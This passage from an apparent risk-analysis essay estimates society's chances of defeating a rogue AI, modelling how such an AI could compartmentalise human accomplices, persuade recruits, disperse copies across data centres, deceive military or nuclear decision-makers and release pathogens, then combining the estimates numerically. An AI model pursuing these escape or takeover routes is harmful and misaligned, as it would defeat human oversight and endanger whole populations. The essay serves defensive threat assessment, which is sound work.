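Any accomplice may get drunk and talk, make a careless mistake or go to the police. In 2020 a member of a Michigan militia group went to the police after other members began discussing killing officers. He became an FBI informant, and agents arrested the plotters before they could kidnap the state's governor. Police can also monitor the services accomplices use to communicate. The FBI secretly ran an encrypted phone service called Anom until 2021, when police in 16 countries used its messages to arrest more than 800 people.

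Let p be the chance that an accomplice gives something away within a year, and c the chance that what they give away exposes the whole network. With n accomplices who act independently,

P(exposure within a year) = 1 − (1 − p × c)ⁿ

The table assumes that p is 2%.

| Accomplices | Every leak exposes the network | One leak in 20 exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
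| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

An AI can keep c low much more easily than a human criminal can. A human gang leader can manage only a few people directly and needs lieutenants, who know a lot and can testify. An AI with hundreds of thousands of copies can deal with each helper separately under a different name, so a helper who confesses may know only that a foreign company paid well. An AI also has no one in its organisation who can sell its files. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for 22 years, and the bureau identified him only after paying a Russian source $7 million for Moscow's file on him.

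The 2% is a guess, and p could be far lower. The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated in 2016, from three exposed scandals, that about four people in a million gave a secret away each year in the best case for the conspirators. At that rate, even a group of 1,000 accomplices would have only a 0.4% chance of a leak in a year. Those scandals involved staff of American government agencies, most of whom probably thought their work was legitimate. Someone who found out they were working for a rogue AI would have far more reason to talk.

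A timely response would help on this route mainly by raising p, the chance that a given accomplice leaks within a year. If the government announced the threat, described how accomplices are typically recruited, and offered rewards and reduced sentences, people with a strange remote employer would start to wonder who it was. Suppose this raised p from 2% to 20%. With 100 accomplices and one leak in 20 exposing the network, the chance of exposure within a year would rise from 10% to 63%.

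### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, is the most careful test of AI persuasion so far. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

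The human persuaders were experienced and had strong incentives to win. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers were professionals who had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
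| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Debaters who had spent eight hours studying and practising against the AI were still 4.1 points behind. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, with about 50 words per message instead of nearly 300. The AI seems to win by making more claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

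In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and canvassers from the charity's former fundraising firm raised it by 7p.

Persuading someone to give away 21p is very different from persuading an engineer to sabotage a power station. The participants were paid volunteers with nothing to lose by agreeing, and few people would commit a serious crime because a stranger sent them a long list of facts. The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A recruiter has to keep an accomplice loyal for longer than that, but an AI could talk to its recruits every day, and nobody has tested what months of daily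 conversation would do.

Averages may also matter little to an AI that needs only a few traitors and can approach a million people. If one person in 10,000 agreed to help and one in 1,000 reported the approach, a million approaches would produce 100 accomplices and 1,000 reports. A careful AI would get more accomplices per report by choosing its targets better and beginning with harmless requests. But large-scale recruitment would still leave a trail of reports if someone connected them, which specialist staff with 448 offences each might not do.

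Deceiving an employee is easier than corrupting one, because a deceived employee thinks they are doing their job. An accountant who believes the chief executive has ordered a payment needs no persuasion to make it. Companies can require several people to approve dangerous actions, so that an AI would have to deceive or recruit all of them.

### Supporters who break no law

An AI could also have supporters who openly want it to keep running. Some people already feel strongly about particular models. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. People might be much more devoted to a rogue AI that had cured their child or paid their rent.

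Police in a democracy can do little about persuasion, and rightly so. In the United States, the government may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is intended and likely to cause imminent lawbreaking. Even advocacy for a designated terrorist group is legal if it is independent, but not if the group directs it. British ministers can ban a terrorist organisation, which makes it a crime to invite support for it, but that law was written for groups of people. It would be easier to use against violent supporters of an AI than against the AI itself.

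Legal protection can also make police slow to act when a movement commits crimes. Aum Shinrikyo was a registered religion in Japan, and the police were reluctant to confront it. By the end of 1994 they had found traces of the nerve agent sarin near its compound, but they did not raid it until March 1995, two days after its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. This case makes Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that an AI might start a religion more plausible.

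Police can still investigate how such a movement gets its money, since secret funding through false donors is a crime in many countries. If voters freely decide to leave an AI running and can change their minds later, humans are still in control and the defence has not failed. It fails if the AI uses the voters' support to gain powers that nobody can take back.

### Estimates for the route through people

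The figures below are judgements of how likely the AI is to do irrecoverable harm mainly through money, accomplices and persuasion. The last column weights the first two by the chance of an effective response in time, as in the network estimates.

| Tier | Timely response | No timely response | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 7% |
| 2 | 6% | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | 15% | 45% | 45% |

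A tier 1 AI could almost certainly steal enough money and hire enough helpers to survive for some time, because North Korea has done both. Taking power would be much harder because it would need the cooperation of many people in several governments. Human conspirators with money and armed supporters usually fail to take power even in one country. The estimate with a timely response is slightly higher than for computer networks because police can't cut off political support the way engineers can cut off a server.

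A tier 2 AI might recruit people better than any intelligence service, and it could choose a few people in key positions instead of building a large network that leaks. The 30% estimate would be too high if most people resist even excellent persuasion when their freedom or their friends are at stake, which no experiment has measured. A tier 3 AI may need far fewer people, since it could replace some of them with machines. The tier 3 estimate without a timely response is therefore slightly below the one for networks, but there is no evidence on how well anyone would resist an AI that understood people far better than they understand themselves.

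## What armed forces and public health services could do

Armed forces can destroy targets they can locate. For a rogue AI, these include data centres, power stations, chip factories, robots and the buildings where its human allies work. Force is useless against a copy of the AI that nobody has found, or against a few racks of chips hidden in an ordinary warehouse. The AI could also attack with drones, trick a nuclear power into attacking, or start a pandemic.

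### What drones did to Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company and reports that it knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon warned within days that recovery would be slow. More strikes followed until early April. By then, fire-suppression systems had flooded some equipment, and Amazon expected repairs to take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026).

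Data centres are easy to hit. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) explains that their fences and cameras protect against intruders on the ground, but the cooling units and generators are exposed to air attack. Destroying some of the cooling units can take a site offline.

But some customers' programs kept running at the damaged sites, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions and use remote backups to restore what they couldn't reach. A rogue AI could do the same. Suppose the baseline adversary runs 300,000 copies spread evenly over 300 sites, and air strikes destroy 95% of the sites. The AI would still have 15 sites and 15,000 copies.

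A government has little reason to bomb a site on its own territory, because police can enter the building and engineers can switch off the machines. Military force matters mainly if armed people defend the site or another government refuses to act.

### Strikes on another country's data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known argument for threatening such strikes. They expect that if one state came close to building a superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Rivals could escalate from spying to covert tampering, then to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

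Hendrycks and his co-authors think that missiles would probably be unnecessary, but that data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic ones. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still get in.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that, without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. He also argues that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to strike. He fears that both would end up ready to start a war on ambiguous evidence.

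Both sides of this dispute assume the target is a rival state's project, which is easier to find than an escaped AI. Mazarr's objection about the number of targets applies even more strongly to a rogue AI, because its stolen hardware would be more scattered. His objection about when to strike applies less strongly, because there is less doubt once a rogue AI has attacked. The two governments would then also have a common enemy, and each could shut down the machines on its own territory without a missile strike.

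Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that no enemy can disable it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making it more resilient. Such measures might well make war between states less likely, but a data centre that an air force can't destroy is also harder to take back from an AI that controls it. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, which would be better for defence against a rogue AI.

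### How many robots and drones an AI could field

To fight, an AI would need soldiers or machines. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), an industry body, counts 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories. About 2 million are in China, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Most industrial robots are arms fixed in place, which would be little use as an army but could help an AI build one. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

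Humanoid robots could do more kinds of work, but there are few of them, and nobody is sure how many. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts of shipments in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, Counterpoint Research more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The counts may differ partly because the groups define humanoids differently. The manufacturer Unitree objects to counting wheeled robots with a human-like torso, which its rival Agibot sells.

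The firms also give different figures for what the robots do. Counterpoint puts 34% in entertainment, 27% in research and in producing training data, and only 13% in manufacturing, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Smart Analytics Global puts more than 70% in "industrial and commercial" use, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Robots hired out for entertainment might count as commercial, so the two claims may be compatible. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026) reports that relatively few humanoids do economically productive work so far.

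Counterpoint expects humanoid robot shipments to pass 50,000 in 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and Smart Analytics Global expects them to reach 500,000 by 2030. Even the 2030 figure is small compared with the more than 20 million people in the world's armed forces.

Agibot and Unitree ship about three-quarters of all humanoid robots. If an AI hacked one company's update system, it might gain control of thousands of robots at once. But the Chinese government would also know which companies to contact, and could order both to disable their robots. In late July 2026, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots on security grounds.

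Military drones are far more numerous. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Most fly for less than half an hour and explode on their target, and soldiers have to charge, arm and launch them. An AI that hijacked a large stock of drones could do severe damage for a short time, but could not hold territory with them.

A tier 1 AI would therefore need people to supply and repair any force it assembled. A tier 2 AI would too, though it might get soldiers to do this by forging orders. The position changes at tier 3 if robots can build and repair other robots. Growing from 100,000 robots to 10 million takes

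log₂(10,000,000 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 6.6 doublings

If the number of robots doubled once a year, the AI would need more than six years to reach 10 million, and governments would have time to find and bomb the factories. If it doubled every month, the AI would reach 10 million in less than seven months. The Japanese company Fanuc already has production lines where robots build robots for weeks with nobody present, but people still make many of the parts and do the repairs.

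### The armed forces as a target

The most dangerous weapons that an AI could use already belong to governments. According to Kahn, several news organisations have reported that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the 2026 strikes on Iran. The Pentagon also runs some of its networks on the same commercial cloud that serves banks. If a model doing intelligence or targeting work went rogue, it could, without firing a weapon, influence the people planning to defeat it. It might leave a data centre off a target list, or make a foreign military exercise look like preparation for war.

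The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may leave people less time to respond and make failures harder to correct. For military decision support and systems close to nuclear weapons, it recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people actually use the AI.

The worst case is a false warning of nuclear attack. RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considers three ways AI might cause a nuclear war (summarised in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain control of the weapons without permission. The AI could deceive them with propaganda about an enemy's intentions or with false technical data and signals. Hendrycks et al. similarly warn of a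 "fog of war machine" that hides what each side is doing.

Independent evidence has exposed false alarms before. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radar directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. Such a check would not help if the satellite and radar data both passed through software that an AI had compromised.

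A tier 1 or tier 2 AI needs the power grid, so it would probably avoid a nuclear war, though it might threaten to start one or create a smaller crisis to keep armies busy. An AI about to lose everything might risk a nuclear war anyway.

### RAND's three extinction scenarios

Vermeer, who studied the last-resort shutdown options, also led RAND's extinction study. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

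| Scenario | What an AI would have to do | RAND's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | Cause a launch through deception or control of weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Obtain and spread them, then reach isolated survivors | Extinction not ruled out |
| Geoengineering | Make vast amounts of powerful greenhouse gases in secret | A true extinction threat, but AI's role unclear |

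In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that the nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, too few to irradiate all usable farmland, and that even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but that some communities would isolate themselves. Vermeer also writes that a few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic that people produce in a year, would make the planet uninhabitable.

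In all three scenarios, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while it prepared, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. A tier 1 or tier 2 AI would lack the last of these. The RAND team also noted that an attacker could combine methods, for instance by using nuclear weapons against survivors of a pandemic.

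The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that taking over requires far less killing than extinction does. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that took control in a similar way could kill everyone else later, at any pace. The Observatory also criticizes RAND for examining only three methods without any reason to think a superintelligence would limit itself to them. It adds that an AI without capable robots could hire people to do the physical work.

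The Rotterdam comparison is weaker than it looks, because a large German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb more cities. Foreign armies also helped the Dutch regain their country five years later. Humanity would have no such help, which makes surrender to an AI more dangerous but also gives people more reason to keep fighting. One reader of the Observatory's article replied that even a rogue AI would have limited tools, and that the critics should have described a tool that RAND had missed.

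The Observatory is right, though, that the study is a poor guide to whether people would keep control, so an estimate of defence can use it mainly to rule out particular plans. The geoengineering plan, for example, would be very difficult to complete in secret within a year. In 2018, scientists sampling the air at distant monitoring stations reported that someone was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas. RAND's scenario requires more than 10,000 times that amount. The scientists took several years to notice the smaller release, but factories making enough gas for RAND's scenario would be much harder to overlook.

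### Defence against a deliberate pandemic

A pandemic could end human control without killing everyone. It would have to kill or keep at home so many of the people who run governments, armies, power grids and food supplies that nobody could organise a response to the AI. Public health services try to prevent this by detecting the disease early, slowing its spread and producing a vaccine.

COVID-19 gives a measured case of all three. The first known patients fell ill in December 2019, and the authorities in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December. By 13 January, Thailand had confirmed the first case outside China. This was fast by historical standards, but early delays are costly because infections grow exponentially. If the number of infections doubles every d days, then over a delay of D days it grows by a factor of

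2^(D/d)

If infections double every three days, a delay of 30 days means about 1,000 times as many infections, and a delay of 45 days means about 33,000 times as many. A deliberate attack could also begin in many cities at once, so there might be no single outbreak to contain.

Once a disease is spreading, people can slow it by keeping apart and wearing protective equipment. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, these measures must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of infections to shrink the outbreak, which is two-thirds when R is 3 and five-sixths when R is 6. A good respirator (a close-fitting mask that filters out at least 95% of airborne test particles) helps against almost any airborne disease, even before scientists have identified it. But in early 2020, the US national stockpile held only about 1% of the respirators that officials said a severe pandemic would require.

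Vaccines took longer. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and an American volunteer received the first trial dose of a vaccine 65 days later. Britain gave a fully tested vaccine to its first patient outside a trial on 8 December, 332 days after the sequence appeared. By the end of 2021, fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had received even one dose. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had directly or indirectly caused about 15 million deaths by then.

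Most of those 332 days went into testing and manufacturing, which governments could shorten if the alternative were collapse. But vaccine developers also had some luck, because scientists had already studied related coronaviruses for years. There is still no vaccine against HIV after four decades of work. An attacker could choose a disease that is hard to vaccinate against, or release several to divide laboratories' efforts. Under existing arrangements, people would have to survive most of the first year without a vaccine.

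COVID-19 killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected in most countries, and electricity and water kept flowing. Nobody knows how many power-station workers would come to work during a pandemic that killed a third of those infected. Such a disease would frighten people into isolating much sooner than they did for COVID-19, and governments would give essential workers the few respirators they had. These responses would help the institutions survive, but they would not protect a country whose essential workers had caught the disease before anyone knew about it.

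### What the trial of laboratory novices measured

The best experimental evidence on whether AI helps people do dangerous biology is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 had access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet.

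| Result | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the main sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row is one person (four against five), so it provides no evidence that AI helped participants finish the main sequence. The difference in growing cells could also be chance (p = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. AI may have helped a little, but the trial was too small to be sure.

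This result is mildly reassuring about an untrained person with a chatbot in mid-2025. We can infer very little from it about a tier 2 AI, for three reasons. The models in the trial were more than a year older than those of late 2026. The participants were novices, while a rogue AI with money could hire experienced scientists who did not know its purpose, or deceive a commercial laboratory. And the trial measured how well people carried out instructions, so it did not test what an AI better than the best human teams might design or plan. The trial does show that laboratory work depends on practical skill that people can't easily get from text, which should slow down a tier 1 AI that has to rely on amateurs.

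### Estimates for the force and pathogen routes

The figures below are judgements of how likely the AI is to cause irrecoverable harm mainly through each route. The force route includes drones, robots, hijacked weapons and a nuclear war that the AI causes by deception. The last column uses the same weights as before.

| Route and tier | Timely response | No timely response | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
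| Force, tier 1 | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Force, tier 2 | 3% | 12% | 11% |
| Force, tier 3 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Pathogens, tier 1 | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Pathogens, tier 2 | 7% | 15% | 14% |
| Pathogens, tier 3 | 25% | 45% | 45% |

At tiers 1 and 2, these figures are lower than for networks and people, mainly because the AI would be attacking the people who keep its machines running. Force is the least promising route for a tier 1 AI. It would have few robots, and its drones would depend on soldiers, so most of the 3% comes from nuclear deception. A tier 2 AI would be much better at deception and might already be working inside a military headquarters. The 12% would be too low if governments connected AI directly to nuclear warning systems.

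A timely response reduces the danger from pathogens less than it reduces the danger from force. Disconnecting an AI stops the drones it is controlling, but a disease it has already released keeps spreading. The response helps mainly if it comes before the release or prevents a second one. The tier 2 estimate without a timely response is 15% because a tier 2 AI could probably find capable scientists to deceive, but would have strong reasons not to kill the engineers it needs.

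A tier 3 AI may no longer need those engineers. If its robots could run power stations and make chips, a pandemic would remove its opponents and leave its machines working. The same robots could defend its data centres, so the tier 3 estimates for both routes depend largely on whether it could build the robots before anyone noticed. Nobody has good evidence on how long that would take.

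## Combining the parts into one estimate

Putting the separate estimates into the joint formula gives a probability of successful defence for each tier. Most of the inputs are judgements, so these probabilities illustrate the method and are not findings. Anyone who disagrees with an input can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### The inputs

The times below are medians in days, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets. For each attack route, the first figure is the chance of irrecoverable harm with a timely response and the second is the chance without one.

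| Input | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to notice the AI | 45 (7–150) | 120 (18–400) | 250 (40–830) |
| Time to decide | 10 (2–33) | 21 (3–70) | 30 (5–100) |
| Time to contain it | 14 (2–47) | 45 (7–150) | 120 (18–400) |
| Workable shutdown method exists | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| Networks | 1% / 8% | 4% / 25% | 15% / 50% |
| Money, accomplices, persuasion | 2% / 10% | 6% / 30% | 15% / 45% |
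| Force | 1% / 3% | 3% / 12% | 20% / 50% |
| Pathogens | 2% / 4% | 7% / 15% | 25% / 45% |
| Other | 1% / 3% | 5% / 15% | 30% / 60% |

The "other" row, for routes that nobody has listed, is new, and its figures are guesses.

### The calculation

As before, r is the chance of an effective response before the AI entrenches itself, which takes 90 days on average. The chance that all five routes fail is s₁ with such a response and s₀ without one. The calculation treats the routes as independent within each case.

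| Step | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r | 0.58 × 0.86 × 0.78 = 0.39 | 0.34 × 0.75 × 0.41 = 0.10 | 0.20 × 0.68 × 0.10 = 0.014 |
| s₁ | 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.93 | 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.93 × 0.95 = 0.77 | 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.30 |
| s₀ | 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.88 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.33 | 0.50 × 0.55 × 0.50 × 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.03 |
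| r × s₁ | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| (1 − r) × s₀ | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| P(defence) | 82% | 38% | 3% |

To get one number, the tiers need weights. With 60% on tier 1, 30% on tier 2 and 10% on tier 3, as in the earlier example of early attacks, the result is

0.6 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 0.03 ≈ 0.61

Tier 1 should get the most weight for two reasons. First, the best systems of late 2026 are near the bottom of that tier, and an attack at tier 3 would probably come years later, when the institutions would have changed. Second, some weak AIs may attack by mistake. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects misjudgements to be especially likely in a conflict between AI and people, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

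The main reason to put less weight on tier 1 is that AI may improve quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) by 2028. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that both dates may be too late.

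The 61% is the chance that people are still in charge after a year, but some contests will still be undecided then. About 37 of the 61 percentage points come from cases where the response is too late but the AI still fails to take power within the year. If half of those cases were undecided after a year, and people went on to win 70% of the undecided ones, the chance that people ultimately stay in charge would be about 55%.

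### Worse and better inputs

The pessimistic case below doubles the average time for all three stages of the response, doubles the odds of irrecoverable harm on every route and halves the odds that a workable shutdown method exists. The optimistic case does the reverse. Both cases adjust odds instead of probabilities because doubling the odds can't push a probability past 100%. For example, it turns a 25% chance (1 to 3) into 40% (2 to 3).

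| Case | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | 63% | 15% | 0.4% | 42% |
| Central | 82% | 38% | 3% | 61% |
| Optimistic | 92% | 64% | 15% | 76% |
| Central, with a shared failure | 77% | 33% | 3% | 56% |
| Central, with fully correlated routes | 93% | 72% | 40% | 82% |

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a shared failure, in which investigators, network defenders and officials all rely on AI tools that secretly share the rogue AI's goals. No response would then come in time, and the odds of harm on every route would double. The weighted result falls by only five points, because the response usually fails in the central case anyway. If the shared failure made defeat certain, the result would be 0.8 × 0.61, or 49%. With the pessimistic inputs as well, it would be 34%. These figures partly double-count the danger, because the network estimates already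 allow for disloyal defensive AI.

In the last row, we assume that any AI that can succeed by a difficult route can also succeed by every easier one. Only the most dangerous route then matters, and the weighted result rises to 82%. The tier 3 figure changes most, from 3% to 40%. The truth is probably between full correlation and independence, so the central estimate is too low.

### Which input matters most

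The next table changes one input at a time and leaves everything else at its central value.

| Input | Change | Worse | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on tier 3 | 50% or 0% | 35% | 67% |
| Route odds without a timely response | doubled or halved | 49% | 72% |
| Average time to entrenchment | 45 or 180 days | 58% | 65% |
| Time to notice the AI | doubled or halved | 59% | 63% |
| Route odds with a timely response | doubled or halved | 59% | 62% |
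| Time to contain the AI | doubled or halved | 60% | 62% |
| Time to decide | doubled or halved | 60% | 61% |

The weight on tier 3 affects the estimate most. Moving ten percentage points of weight to it from tiers 1 and 2, in proportion, lowers the estimate by about six points. Once tier 3 has more than 27% of the weight, society is more likely to lose than to win. Someone who expects only a tier 3 AI to attack would estimate 3%, and evidence about police forces and power grids would hardly change that. Two people who agree about every institution can therefore reach very different estimates if they weight the tiers differently.

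The chances of harm without a timely response come next, because most attacks in the model don't get one. The three response times look less important than they are if only one is improved, because the other two stages stay as slow as before. Halving all three gives 65%.

### What other forecasters have estimated

Few people have published a number for society's chances against an AI that is already attacking it. Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance of disempowerment after a trillion dollars of damage, which implies a 60% chance of avoiding it. Several reviewers of his report also estimated this step. Leopold Aschenbrenner's figures imply an 80% chance of avoiding disempowerment. He expected control of computing power and help from other AIs to make correction fairly easy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was pessimistic about how civilisation would respond, gave 5%. Eli Lifland gave 20%, Neel Nanda 36%,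 Ben Garfinkel 70% and the philosopher David Thorstad 99.5%. The median of the nine named reviewers who estimated this step separately was 50%.

Superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment were much more optimistic. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports that they put this step at 5%, which implies a 95% chance of successful defence. But their answers do not fit together. They gave the whole chain a 1% probability, while their figures for the six premises multiply to

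0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.2%

If the 1% and the other five premises are right, the chance of disempowerment at this step must be about 24%, so the implied chance of successful defence falls to 76%. Carlsmith has not moved far towards the forecasters' numbers, partly because their record on long-term questions is less proven.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive. The closest to this question is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity. The paper uses illustrative chances of 10% to 90% for oversight, assuming that the other three ways have failed, and describes the highest figures as too optimistic. It counts survival only if people last for thousands of years, so a society that defeated one AI but lost to its successor would count as a failure. Its figures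 should therefore be lower than an estimate for a single attack.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about the chances of catastrophe and extinction. *The Extinction Tournament* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 alive. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The median specialist gave 12% and 3%. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe suggests that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction 18% of the time using the superforecasters' medians and 25% using the specialists', so humanity would survive 82% or 75% of the time.

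But people could survive a catastrophe and still lose control to AI. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess of 25% for the chance that an AI takeover would cause extinction. At that rate, takeovers are four times as likely as extinction, so the specialists' 3% chance of extinction implies a 12% chance of takeover, the same as their figure for catastrophe. If every takeover also killed at least 10% of people, the specialists' implied chance of keeping control after a catastrophe would be zero instead of 75%. The conversion is too sensitive to this one guess to be useful. It also leaves out every attack that people stop before it kills 10% of humanity.

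| Forecast | Implied chance of successful defence | Main difference from this question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith | 60% | Starts after $1 trillion of damage; allows reform until 2070 |
| Nine reviewers, median | 50% | Same |
| Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises | 76–95% | Same |
| Cappelen and colleagues | 10–90% | Illustrative; covers thousands of years |
| Tournament participants | 75–82% | Measures survival, and only after mass death |

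Most other forecasts cannot be converted into a chance of successful defence, because they combine the chance of an attack with the chance of losing to it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. If both groups accepted a 61% chance of successful defence, the concerned group would have to put the chance of an attack at 51%, and the sceptics at 0.3%. Both forecasts are also compatible with almost any other figure for defence. The same is true of the median of 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, which covered both extinction and severe disempowerment.

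Newer surveys have the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of people within some five-year period by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The same panel gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050. Comparing these forecasts doesn't show how often society would survive an attack by a rogue AI, because respondents mostly expected the smaller events to be cyberattacks and infrastructure errors, many of which would involve no rogue AI.

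*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts about 24 risks. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so a society could suffer several of these catastrophes without coming close to losing control.

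Forecasting records don't settle whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters and specialists on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that they did about equally well overall. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a remark that people who estimate the chance of doom are "just giving you their gut feeling". Estimates of whether defence would succeed are not much better founded, but splitting them into parts at least shows where people disagree.

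### Common errors

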